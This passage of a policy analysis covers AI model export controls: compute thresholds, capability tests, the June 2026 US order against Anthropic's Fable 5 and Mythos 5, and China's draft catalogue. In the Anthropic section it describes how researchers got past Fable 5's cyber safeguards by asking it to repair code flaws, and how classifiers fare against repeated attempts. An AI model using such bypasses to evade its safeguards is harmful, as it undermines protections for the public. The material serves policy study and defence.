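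The framework nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, about the announcement. In May 2026, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the framework remained legally in effect until BIS formally rescinded it. GAO also found that the policy of not enforcing the framework was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress.

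BIS removed entry 4E091 on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept some of the framework's provisions on chips, including those that apply American rules worldwide to advanced chips made abroad.

The legal authority to control weights did not come from the framework and remains in place. As GAO explains, the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department decide what goes on the control list and require licences for it. The Act also exempts such rules from the usual period of public notice and comment, so BIS was able to put the 2025 framework into effect before receiving any comments. A future administration could restore 4E091, with the same threshold or another, about as quickly as officials could draft it. The department can also act without a threshold, as it did in June 2026 when it named two of Anthropic's models.

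### Why regulators like compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for using training compute. They consider it the best available way to identify general-purpose models that deserve a closer look, because it correlates with ability and officials can measure it early and check it from outside.

The correlation between training compute and capability comes from what researchers call scaling laws. When developers increase parameters, training text and compute together, a model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve. More compute with the same methods generally produces a more capable model, but nobody can tell from the curve whether that model has a specific dangerous skill.

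A practical advantage of compute thresholds is that developers set a compute budget before training, so they already know whether the finished model will need a licence and can plan their security to match. Officials can test a model's abilities only once it exists, and by then somebody may already have stolen or shared the weights.

A training run of 10^26 operations is also difficult to conceal. On H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak, it takes about 70 million chip-hours, or some 32,000 chips for three months. At two dollars per chip-hour, that comes to $140 million. The chip supplier, the data-centre operator and the electricity company would all know that a large project was under way. Counting operations takes little work because developers already keep records of their training runs, whereas a good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons takes specialists a lot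 of time.

All this applies best to large runs. Training DeepSeek-V3 used 2,048 chips for less than two months, and enforcing a much lower threshold would mean looking for jobs that resemble much ordinary commercial computing.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

Critics object that compute thresholds lead officials to measure what is convenient instead of what is harmful. Heim and Koessler cite Hooker (2024), who doubts that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may soon become obsolete. Gupta and Reddie go further, calling it a "mirage" to think that danger depends mainly on the compute that went into a model, and they give military examples. Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of parameters, on small Nvidia computers about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train models to find the radar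 and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

Such systems fall far below the threshold. If an image detector needs 3 × 10^10 operations to process one picture and three times as many to learn from it, training it on 100,000 pictures, 100 times each, takes about 10^18 operations. That is one hundred-millionth of 10^26, and a good gaming card could finish the training in an afternoon.

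Gupta and Reddie also mention earlier research in which a drug-discovery system, used to look for harmful compounds instead, generated thousands of potentially lethal ones. Many were not on any official watchlist.

These examples show that a compute threshold leaves out a lot of military AI. They are weaker evidence that BIS put the threshold in the wrong place, because entry 4E091 was aimed at general models that could advise an amateur on weapons or carry out cyberattacks, not at targeting systems for drones. Lowering the threshold would not help with those systems, because at 10^18 operations the licence requirement would also cover student projects.

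A capable general model below 10^26 is a more damaging counterexample, and Kimi K3 may well be one. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it has carried out a complete attack on a simulated company network. If the estimate of 2.8 × 10^25 is roughly right, K3 was trained with about a quarter of the compute at which BIS expected serious risks to begin. K3 would have been exempt anyway as an open model, but a closed model with the same training and abilities would also have needed no licence, because its training compute would have been below the threshold.

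### Harmless models above it

Examples of the opposite error are harder to find, since a developer who spends $140 million on one training run usually wants a model that can do almost anything. But a company could train a 100-billion-parameter video generator on 170 trillion tokens of film, using just over 10^26 operations, and the model might be unable to write code or explain a chemical reaction. Entry 4E091 made no exception for such a model, because it applied to any "artificial intelligence model" and the rising threshold depended on operations rather than on what the model could do.

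Gupta and Reddie would exempt the video generator from controls. Their alternative definition of "weaponization" depends on what people intend to do with a system or what it can immediately do, so it covers a small model that designs pathogens but not a large one with no credible misuse. As things stand, wrongly restricting the video generator is a less serious mistake than missing a dangerous model. It would mean some paperwork and lost sales for a few rich companies, whereas missing a dangerous model defeats the purpose of the control.

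### A fixed number in a moving field

Both errors grow over time. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected leading developers to increase their training compute several-fold each year. If the largest training runs are exactly at the threshold today and grow fourfold a year, the largest in three years will use 64 times the threshold, and the rule will cover many middling models. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that amount halves every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now will take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, far below the threshold.

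A fixed threshold can therefore become too low for a government that wants only to protect its lead over rivals, because that lead lies with ever larger models. The same threshold can become too high for a government worried about misuse, because training a model with a given dangerous ability takes less and less compute. Raising the threshold, as BIS planned, helps with the first problem but makes the second worse.

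Compute used after training also doesn't count towards the 10^26 threshold, though a user can often get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer or try many times. Heim and Koessler point out that governments can instead set a threshold on the computing infrastructure a company possesses, which it can use to run models as well as train them. Biden's order included such a threshold, at 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. It would cover a company that serves millions of people, but not someone running a few copies of a model.

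Gupta and Reddie also argue that Washington never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so a debate about security easily became a negotiation over business interests, first when the Commerce Department dropped the framework and again when it let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The press release of May 2025 partly supports this. Its specific objections to the framework concern industry and diplomacy, though it also promises to keep American technology from adversaries and announces new guidance on the misuse and diversion of chips. But an administration that wanted to sell chips could have abandoned a threshold based on tests just as easily, and companies would have lobbied over the tests.

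### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure, but they argue that officials should use it only to choose which models to examine. Heim and Koessler recommend using it to trigger notification, tests and risk assessments, whose results can then determine the precautions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute as an initial filter and argues that it cannot replace thresholds based on capability or risk, because they serve different purposes.

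Broadly, the European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a possible "systemic risk" and requires its provider to evaluate it and assess the dangers. The provider may argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the European Commission can add a model from below the threshold, so officials can correct mistakes in both directions.

Entry 4E091 was much stricter. Exporters of models trained with more than 10^26 operations faced a presumption of denial for most destinations, and no test of a model could exempt it. The defence of compute as a filter is convincing for the 2023 executive order and the European law, but not for 4E091. BIS could have used compute more like a filter by requiring tests above some lower threshold and a licence only for models that the tests showed to be dangerous. China's draft controls reuse the 10^26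 figure but combine it with other tests.

Even then, the threshold has to be low enough to cover the models that matter. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a third of the compute set by the European threshold. A threshold of 10^24 operations would include it, along with the 30-billion-parameter model trained on ten trillion tokens, but officials would have many more models to test, and many of the developers would be in China and under no obligation to cooperate.

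Gupta and Reddie would instead have an independent public body continuously test what people can achieve with different combinations of data, methods and hardware. The Commerce Department would then adjust its thresholds to the results. If a cluster of mid-range chips is enough to find software vulnerabilities automatically, the department would lower the threshold to cover that cluster. This would keep the thresholds accurate as long as the dangerous work needs a cluster. Once a laptop is enough, the threshold would have to be too low for a government to plausibly enforce.

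## Model controls: thresholds set by what a model can do

A capability threshold restricts a model based on what it can do in tests, regardless of its size or training compute. It avoids the main weakness of the 10^26 rule, under which a developer with efficient methods could train a dangerous model without needing a licence. But it is much harder to apply, because someone has to decide which abilities matter, find out whether a model has them, and defend the answer to a company that may lose a product over it. The United States first restricted models on these grounds in June 2026, when it hurriedly imposed controls on models made by Anthropic.

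### Scores, judgements and named models

Officials can set a capability threshold as a test score. They choose the tasks, the conditions (tools, time and number of attempts) and the pass mark. They could, for instance, require a licence for any model that completes the 32-step simulated network attack in at least five of ten attempts. On the July results, the strongest closed models would need a licence and Kimi K3, which succeeded once, would not. If the test is public, developers can run it before they decide where to sell. The regulator has to build the test, get access to each model with its safeguards off, and write new tasks as models master the old ones.

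A regulator can instead have evaluators judge whether a model gives serious help with a particular harm, such as making a pathogen, beyond what people could manage with a search engine and textbooks. Researchers call this added help "uplift". Evaluators may use test scores as evidence, but they must also consider which steps of the task are hardest and whether the model helps with those. The regulator needs weapons specialists as well as AI specialists, and a definition of "serious" that would be upheld on appeal. Ideally, it would also have trials in which only some of the volunteers use the model. This threshold is the one most directly tied to the harm, but developers will struggle to predict whether a model will be judged to cross it.

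Officials can also name specific models that need a licence. Officials need a legal power and some grounds for using it, and the decision can take effect the same evening. Other developers then know that those models need a licence, but not what would make their own models need one.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump ordered officials to develop a score-based threshold ten days before his administration acted against Anthropic. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave them 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It also required them to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service,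 decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The tests do not cover biological or chemical weapons.

The order also provided for a voluntary framework in which developers can ask whether a model still under development would be covered. If it would, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Trump stated in the order that none of this authorised a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or distributing models.

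Officials finished the framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. According to The Next Web, they classified the benchmarks and the threshold, which they share with developers "as appropriate". They did not classify the framework itself, but a White House official said that this did not oblige them to broadcast it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a meeting about the draft on 4 August, and quotes McGuire's objection that a government cannot regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director would not say later that month which companies were taking part.

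### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the general public, with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, checking conversations and blocking dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use it.

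On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any destination, or to give access to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to Reuters journalists who saw the letter (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026).

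Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Under section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department may impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to an expert whom Reuters consulted, the department had never used this power before.
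- Under section 744.22(b) of the regulations, BIS may require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The stated concern was therefore that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. Lutnick did not explain why that risk made these restrictions necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter. The law firm also points out that the order was broader than its stated grounds, because the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries but the licence requirement applied to every foreign person in the world.

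The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how differently the two sides described this. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow trick, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and said that this had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known.

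Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Many of them used such models to find and fix flaws in their own companies' software.

### Trusted partners, then withdrawal

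On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained, so for four days some customers could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but none could use the heavily guarded Fable 5. That makes sense if the government was worried about who might use the model, since a power company is easier to vet than the public.

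Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. He based the decision on a new BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented by" the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more innocent requests for help with code. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, but it still limited the model to approved organisations and continued to discuss new ones with the government.

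The Commerce Department's own testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is harder to see why the old ones were unacceptable on 12 June.

### An order without a threshold

Lutnick named two models but published no threshold. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked him which criteria he had applied and whether the department had evaluated all models by the same standard. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other publicly available models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, which is the most important question for the circumvention argument.

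Anthropic said other models could do at least what Amazon's report described. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of them, though Anthropic left this out of its statement on the day of the order. All eight older models that Anthropic lists could exploit it too, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is even roughly right, the order did not deny foreign intelligence services this ability, since they could get it from a Chinese company's model. The order may still have lowered the risk that they would obtain other abilities, since Anthropic itself calls Mythos 5 more effective at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model.

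The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that officials had acted because of the dangers they saw in letting the model spread, not because Amazon's chief executive had telephoned (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. BIS had not consulted other departments as it would on a licence application, and he said the law did not require it to. He also said that companies which ignored the voluntary route now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer might reasonably take that as a warning, even though Trump's order said there was no mandatory licence.

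Other companies seem to have understood that the government expected their cooperation. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was restricting the release of a new model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI is not known to have received a letter requiring this. It publicly called the restriction a short-term step and made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model later in July.

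Is-informed letters usually work on a smaller scale. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department regularly uses them to stop a supplier from selling chips or chip-making equipment to particular customers, often as a first step towards a public rule. The article suggests that the department may have to rely on one-off directives for AI models unless the government is willing to consider wider safety regulation.

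Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the order did lasting damage by showing foreign customers that they can lose access to American models overnight. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the next day, and they consider the timing deliberate. Z.ai could not have trained the model in a day, so the order could have affected only when and how the company announced it. Their argument about trust is stronger, because a foreign bank that needs a model to keep working next month has a good reason to prefer weights it can store on its own servers, even if the model is somewhat worse.

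### Whether an answer is an export

Suppose a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a program for mistakes, and the model replies while its weights stay on a server in the United States. If nothing has been exported, BIS has no power over the exchange, however capable the model is.

The case against calling access to Fable an export starts with the regulations' terms. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or code. The BIS opinions on remote computing, including another from 2011, support the same conclusion for software, as long as the customer receives no technology or source code. In January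 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items and so suggests that BIS does not already have it.

The government could argue for the opposite reading because customers can use a model's answers for distillation, so the answers carry some of the model with them. The essay gives a good counterexample from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that machines can run. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports and so do not treat it as a release of source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make an answer a release of the weights.

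Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, which treats the model's answers as the controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Working attack code that a model gives a foreign user might qualify, if the regulations cover the cyberattack tools it helps to build. But a control on such answers would be narrow, and it would not obviously justify a ban on all foreign use unless officials could show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Lutnick's order applied to the models as a whole, and he did not say which controlled items they helped anyone to develop.

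Sending model weights abroad, or letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco work with them, clearly fits the ordinary meaning of an export. Much of the order could therefore have been lawful as applied to Anthropic's foreign staff but unlawful as applied to its customers.

The view that answering a prompt is not an export seems stronger under the existing texts. No court has decided the matter, and the November rule on rented chips did not address it. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

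If the stronger reading is right, Congress would have to act before BIS could apply any capability threshold to hosted models. Hosted models are also the only ones that officials can still switch off after release.

### Why ability is hard to measure

A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a different prompt, better tools or more attempts might have succeeded. Before Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic, the American and British governments and several private firms spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Three days after the release, officials had a report of a method that got past them, which amounted to asking the model to repair the flaws.

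Whether Kimi K3 "can" carry out the simulated network attack depends on how many attempts an official thinks a real attacker would get. If K3's true success rate is 10 per cent per attempt and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 90 per cent chance in 22.

Small samples also make a pass mark unreliable. Suppose a model needs a licence if it succeeds in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would still reach five about 37 per cent of the time, and a company with a lot of money at stake would ask for a rerun. With a hundred attempts and a pass mark of fifty, the chance of reaching the mark falls to about 3 per cent, but the test costs ten times as much.

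A model can become more capable after release. Users write software that lets it run commands, keep notes and check its own work, and they fine-tune it on examples of the task. If the developer hosts the model, the regulator can test it again and demand changes, but once the weights are published, a later test comes too late because the regulator no longer has anyone to license. Before clearing an open model, a regulator must therefore predict what outsiders will be able to do with it over several years. It should also test the model without safeguards, since users can remove them.

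Tests also saturate, meaning that models all do so well that the scores no longer distinguish them. If eight older models, down to Haiku 4.5, can all write the same exploit as Fable 5, as in Anthropic's comparison, that task cannot justify a control on Fable 5 alone. Harder tasks solve the problem until the next generation of models arrives. Developers can't train their models on the NSA's questions because they have never seen them, but outsiders can't check whether the agency's benchmark has saturated.

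Finally, the test result comes only late in training or after it. By then, foreign engineers have probably been working with the weights for months, and the developer has already paid for the training and will lobby against restrictions.

### Compute triggers and licences tied to safeguards

The compute filter that Heim and Koessler recommend partly solves the timing problem. A developer planning a training run above the trigger could guard the weights as if they were controlled until test results arrive. Evaluators could start by testing unfinished versions of the model, which the June executive order already allows on a voluntary basis.

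But small distilled models may never reach the trigger. A regulator can add others, such as high scores on public benchmarks, and China's draft controls include a criterion based on a model's ranking. Each extra trigger catches more capable small models and more harmless ones, but a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test, which is much less burdensome than an unnecessary ban.

Another reply is to accept that the model has the ability and make the licence depend on how the developer controls its use. The dispute over Anthropic in effect ended this way, with the public getting the model with strong classifiers and vetted organisations getting it with fewer restrictions. BIS could make this a rule by letting a developer sell a model abroad if its safeguards withstand an agreed set of attacks, and sell a less restricted version only to approved customers.

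Officials would then have to measure safeguards, which is not obviously easier than measuring ability. Anthropic says that the industry has no agreed way to rate the severity of a "jailbreak", the usual name for a trick that gets past them. The company is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take the user beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models?
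- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and how many retries does it take to turn the result into an attack?
- How easily could someone else discover the technique?

A block rate alone doesn't show how well a classifier stops someone who keeps trying. If it stops 99 per cent of attempts, and attempts are independent, somebody who tries a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The scale would capture some of this by including a question about retries. Anthropic also uses monitoring to catch people who keep trying, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate. Anthropic says the few answers that got past the new classifier might not have been detailed enough to help an attacker.

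The question about available tools means that the same jailbreak of a closed model scores lower as open models improve, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. That is sensible if officials want to know whether blocking one product achieves anything, but the score would fall even though the danger to the public had not. The rising compute threshold that BIS planned has the same drawback.

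None of these safeguards work for open-weight models, because the developer cannot place a classifier between the user and a model running on the user's own computer. A licence that requires such safeguards would in practice forbid the open release of any model above the threshold.

### No published test for exports

As of December 2026, no government appears to use a published test of a model's abilities to decide whether the model needs an export licence. The Chinese ranking test is still a draft. The American benchmark covers only cyber abilities, and officials keep its threshold secret. A model that exceeds the threshold becomes eligible for early review but does not need a licence as a result.

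There are decent reasons to keep the test questions secret, since publishing them would let developers train for the test and might give attackers ideas. These reasons apply much less to the threshold itself. For example, BIS could announce that it will control models able to take over a defended corporate network without human help, and still keep the details of the simulated network secret. Exporters would then at least know which ability to look for.

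Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category on the Commerce Control List, to control models based on what they can do. BIS could publish the technical parameters that concern it there, so that every developer faces the same rule. Morrison Foerster mentions no such control on models among the changes that BIS made in November.

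## China's draft controls: compute, size and ranking tests together

China has published draft thresholds for models, while the American government has dropped its compute threshold and keeps its cyber threshold secret. The Chinese thresholds are in Announcement No. 48, which the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) issued jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, a large model needs an export licence if it meets any one of three tests, which concern its training compute, size and place in a world ranking.

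The ministries want to amend China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the catalogue as one of China's three main lists of controlled exports; the other two cover dual-use items. The proposal would add 14 technologies to the prohibited part and 26 to the restricted part. Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power.

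### A draft list and a duty already in force

The thresholds are still a proposal. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Until they do, nobody needs a licence under the new entries.

The announcement also created a duty that took effect at once. A company must now register with the Ministry of Commerce before it exports any technology on the draft list, including exports that it had begun but not finished by 16 October. It has to register in four situations:

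- It transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by selling the intellectual property.
- It licenses technology held in China for use abroad.
- The technology's owner, or whoever controls it, becomes a foreign party.
- The ministry tells it to register.

The company reports who will receive the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. The announcement gives officials no power to refuse a registration. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that officials want to know in advance what companies plan to export.

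The rule on foreign ownership recalls a recent dispute over Manus, a Chinese start-up known for its AI agent. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December the American company Meta announced it would buy the firm for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and blocked the purchase in April 2026. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, says the case played an important part in turning Beijing towards formal controls.

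### Any one of three tests

The same article lists the tests for large models:

1. The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train the model, the figure that BIS chose in 2025.
2. The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its abilities put it in the global top ten.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which meets the second test, so the draft covers it even if Moonshot trained it with only the estimated 2.8 × 10^25 operations. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also have more than 2 trillion parameters.

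DeepSeek-V4-Pro is smaller, at 1.6 trillion parameters, but it meets the ranking test because it is among the world's ten best models. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on ten trillion tokens would almost certainly meet none of the three tests. It would fall short of the compute threshold by a factor of 55 and the size threshold by a factor of 67, and it would be unlikely to reach the top ten.

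The size test catches many models that the compute test misses, because large models now tend to use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. Training a 2-trillion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the compute threshold, if the model used the same share of its parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3.

Size is also easy to verify in an open model, since anyone who downloads the weights can count them. But developers can easily avoid the threshold. A company that would do equally well with 1.9 trillion parameters or 2.1 trillion now has a reason to build the smaller model.

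### What the ranking test adds

The ranking test depends only on how good the model is, so a developer cannot avoid it by training more efficiently. DeepSeek-V3 was far below both the compute and size thresholds. If the draft had been in force when the model was released, only its ranking could have made it subject to the controls.

The threshold for meeting the ranking test also changes without any action by officials. If a Chinese model ranks eighth and rivals release three better ones, it drops to eleventh and no longer meets the test, even though its capabilities haven't changed. This suits a government that wants to stay ahead of rivals, but not one worried about misuse. Because the ranking is global, American developers could in principle fill all ten places, and the test would then cover no Chinese models.

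BIS planned a rising compute threshold, which efficient competitors would hardly have affected. The Chinese ranking test is affected by any better model, open or closed, however little its developer spent on training.

The other two tests, for compute and size, have fixed thresholds. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would still meet the size test after falling out of the top ten, and in a few years ordinary models may be that large. Officials would have to revise the catalogue to correct this. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson promises to adjust it and remove technologies that are no longer advanced, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), a question-and-answer text on a financial news site.

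The result of the ranking test depends on which leaderboard officials use. Some leaderboards reflect which answers users prefer and others count solved problems, so the same model can be sixth on one and fifteenth on another. Several versions of one company's model might take up several places. Before releasing a model, a developer also has to decide whether to register, but the model has no public rank at that point. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told 玉渊谭天 that they now mainly wanted to know whether clearer operating instructions would follow.

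### Training data and agents

The draft has separate rules for models trained on sensitive Chinese data. It prohibits the export of models trained on what the government classes as "core data" and requires a licence for those trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. These rules apply to models of any size, so they are the most likely of the draft's model rules to affect small models. A hospital model with a few billion parameters could need a licence because of the records it was trained on, even if it performs only moderately well on other tasks.

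The draft also covers agents, meaning software that uses a model to plan a task and carry it out with other programs. An agent technology needs a licence if it meets any one of these standards:

- **Planning:** it can break a task into at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and complete at least 90 per cent of them.
- **Teamwork:** it can run at least 60 agents at once, which agree at least 85 per cent of the time and take no more than twice as long as one agent.
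- **Tools:** it can work with at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one at least 90 per cent of the time, and succeed equally often when it combines three or more.

These are capability thresholds in the strict sense, because a competitor's progress does not change whether an agent meets them. They are less demanding than they look, because an agent that completes 90 per cent of its subtasks will finish a chain of 20 only about 12 per cent of the time if every subtask has to succeed and it cannot retry. They also measure competence in general, so a program that plans warehouse deliveries could need a licence.

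Officials account for danger mainly through the agent's intended use. A high-performing agent moves from the restricted list to the prohibited one if its developer built it specifically or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. Two other entries cover harmful abilities directly. The draft prohibits exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and requires a licence to export technology for AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. It is unclear how the licence requirement would apply to general models, since many of them can now do some of this work.

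### How the draft treats openness

Chinese officials ask whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. As 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua, the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson applied this to the usual ways of offering a model abroad. For a restricted model, the answers come to roughly this:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
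|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, website or programming interface | Not an export |
| Puts a light version on users' own devices | Not an export |
| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a customer's servers abroad | Export, needs an ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export, eligible for an automatic licence |
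| Has already published the weights | Outside the controls |

With an automatic licence, a company can in effect export as soon as it files the paperwork. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business news site Caixin (财新网), also reports that the draft leaves past releases alone and that future ones can get automatic licences.

The exemption for published weights removes most of the draft's effect on the models that meet the tests. DeepSeek has published V4-Pro in full under a permissive licence, and 荣 expects no real restriction on it or on the open versions of K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Because ERNIE 5.0 is closed, Baidu would need an ordinary licence to install it on the servers of a bank in Jakarta, though it could let the bank use the model over the internet. The draft restricts closed models more than open ones, as the American framework of 2025 did.

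China's draft does not restrict hosted access, even to models it otherwise restricts, whereas the US order to Anthropic in June did.

The exemption for light versions on users' devices may cover compressed or distilled copies of restricted models. If it does, a Chinese company could put such a copy on foreign laptops and phones without a licence, even though the copy's weights would leave the country. Under BIS's 2025 entry, by contrast, compressing a controlled model did not free it from control.

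### The first registrations

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. The report did not name the models.

English-language reports made this sound more like a permit. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes a translation in which the companies "obtained" rights to release and license their models, but in the Chinese original they completed the registration and the releases. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) also calls it an approval, but notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models.

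The evidence is thin, since it comes from one state-affiliated account and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. If the account is right, registration delayed neither company by more than a few days. The procedure still does not fit open release well, because the form has fields for a recipient and a destination, and a developer that publishes weights cannot name either one.

### Routine update or power in reserve

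Chinese officials describe the revision as routine and say it is not aimed at any country. They have changed the catalogue several times since 2001. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, says in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that regular updates can stop others from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technology. Yuyuan Tantian adds that officials consulted leading companies beforehand and explained at greater length what they would not control than what they would. The account also argues that publishing weights helps safety, because testing a model costs far less than training one and many more researchers can then look for dangers.

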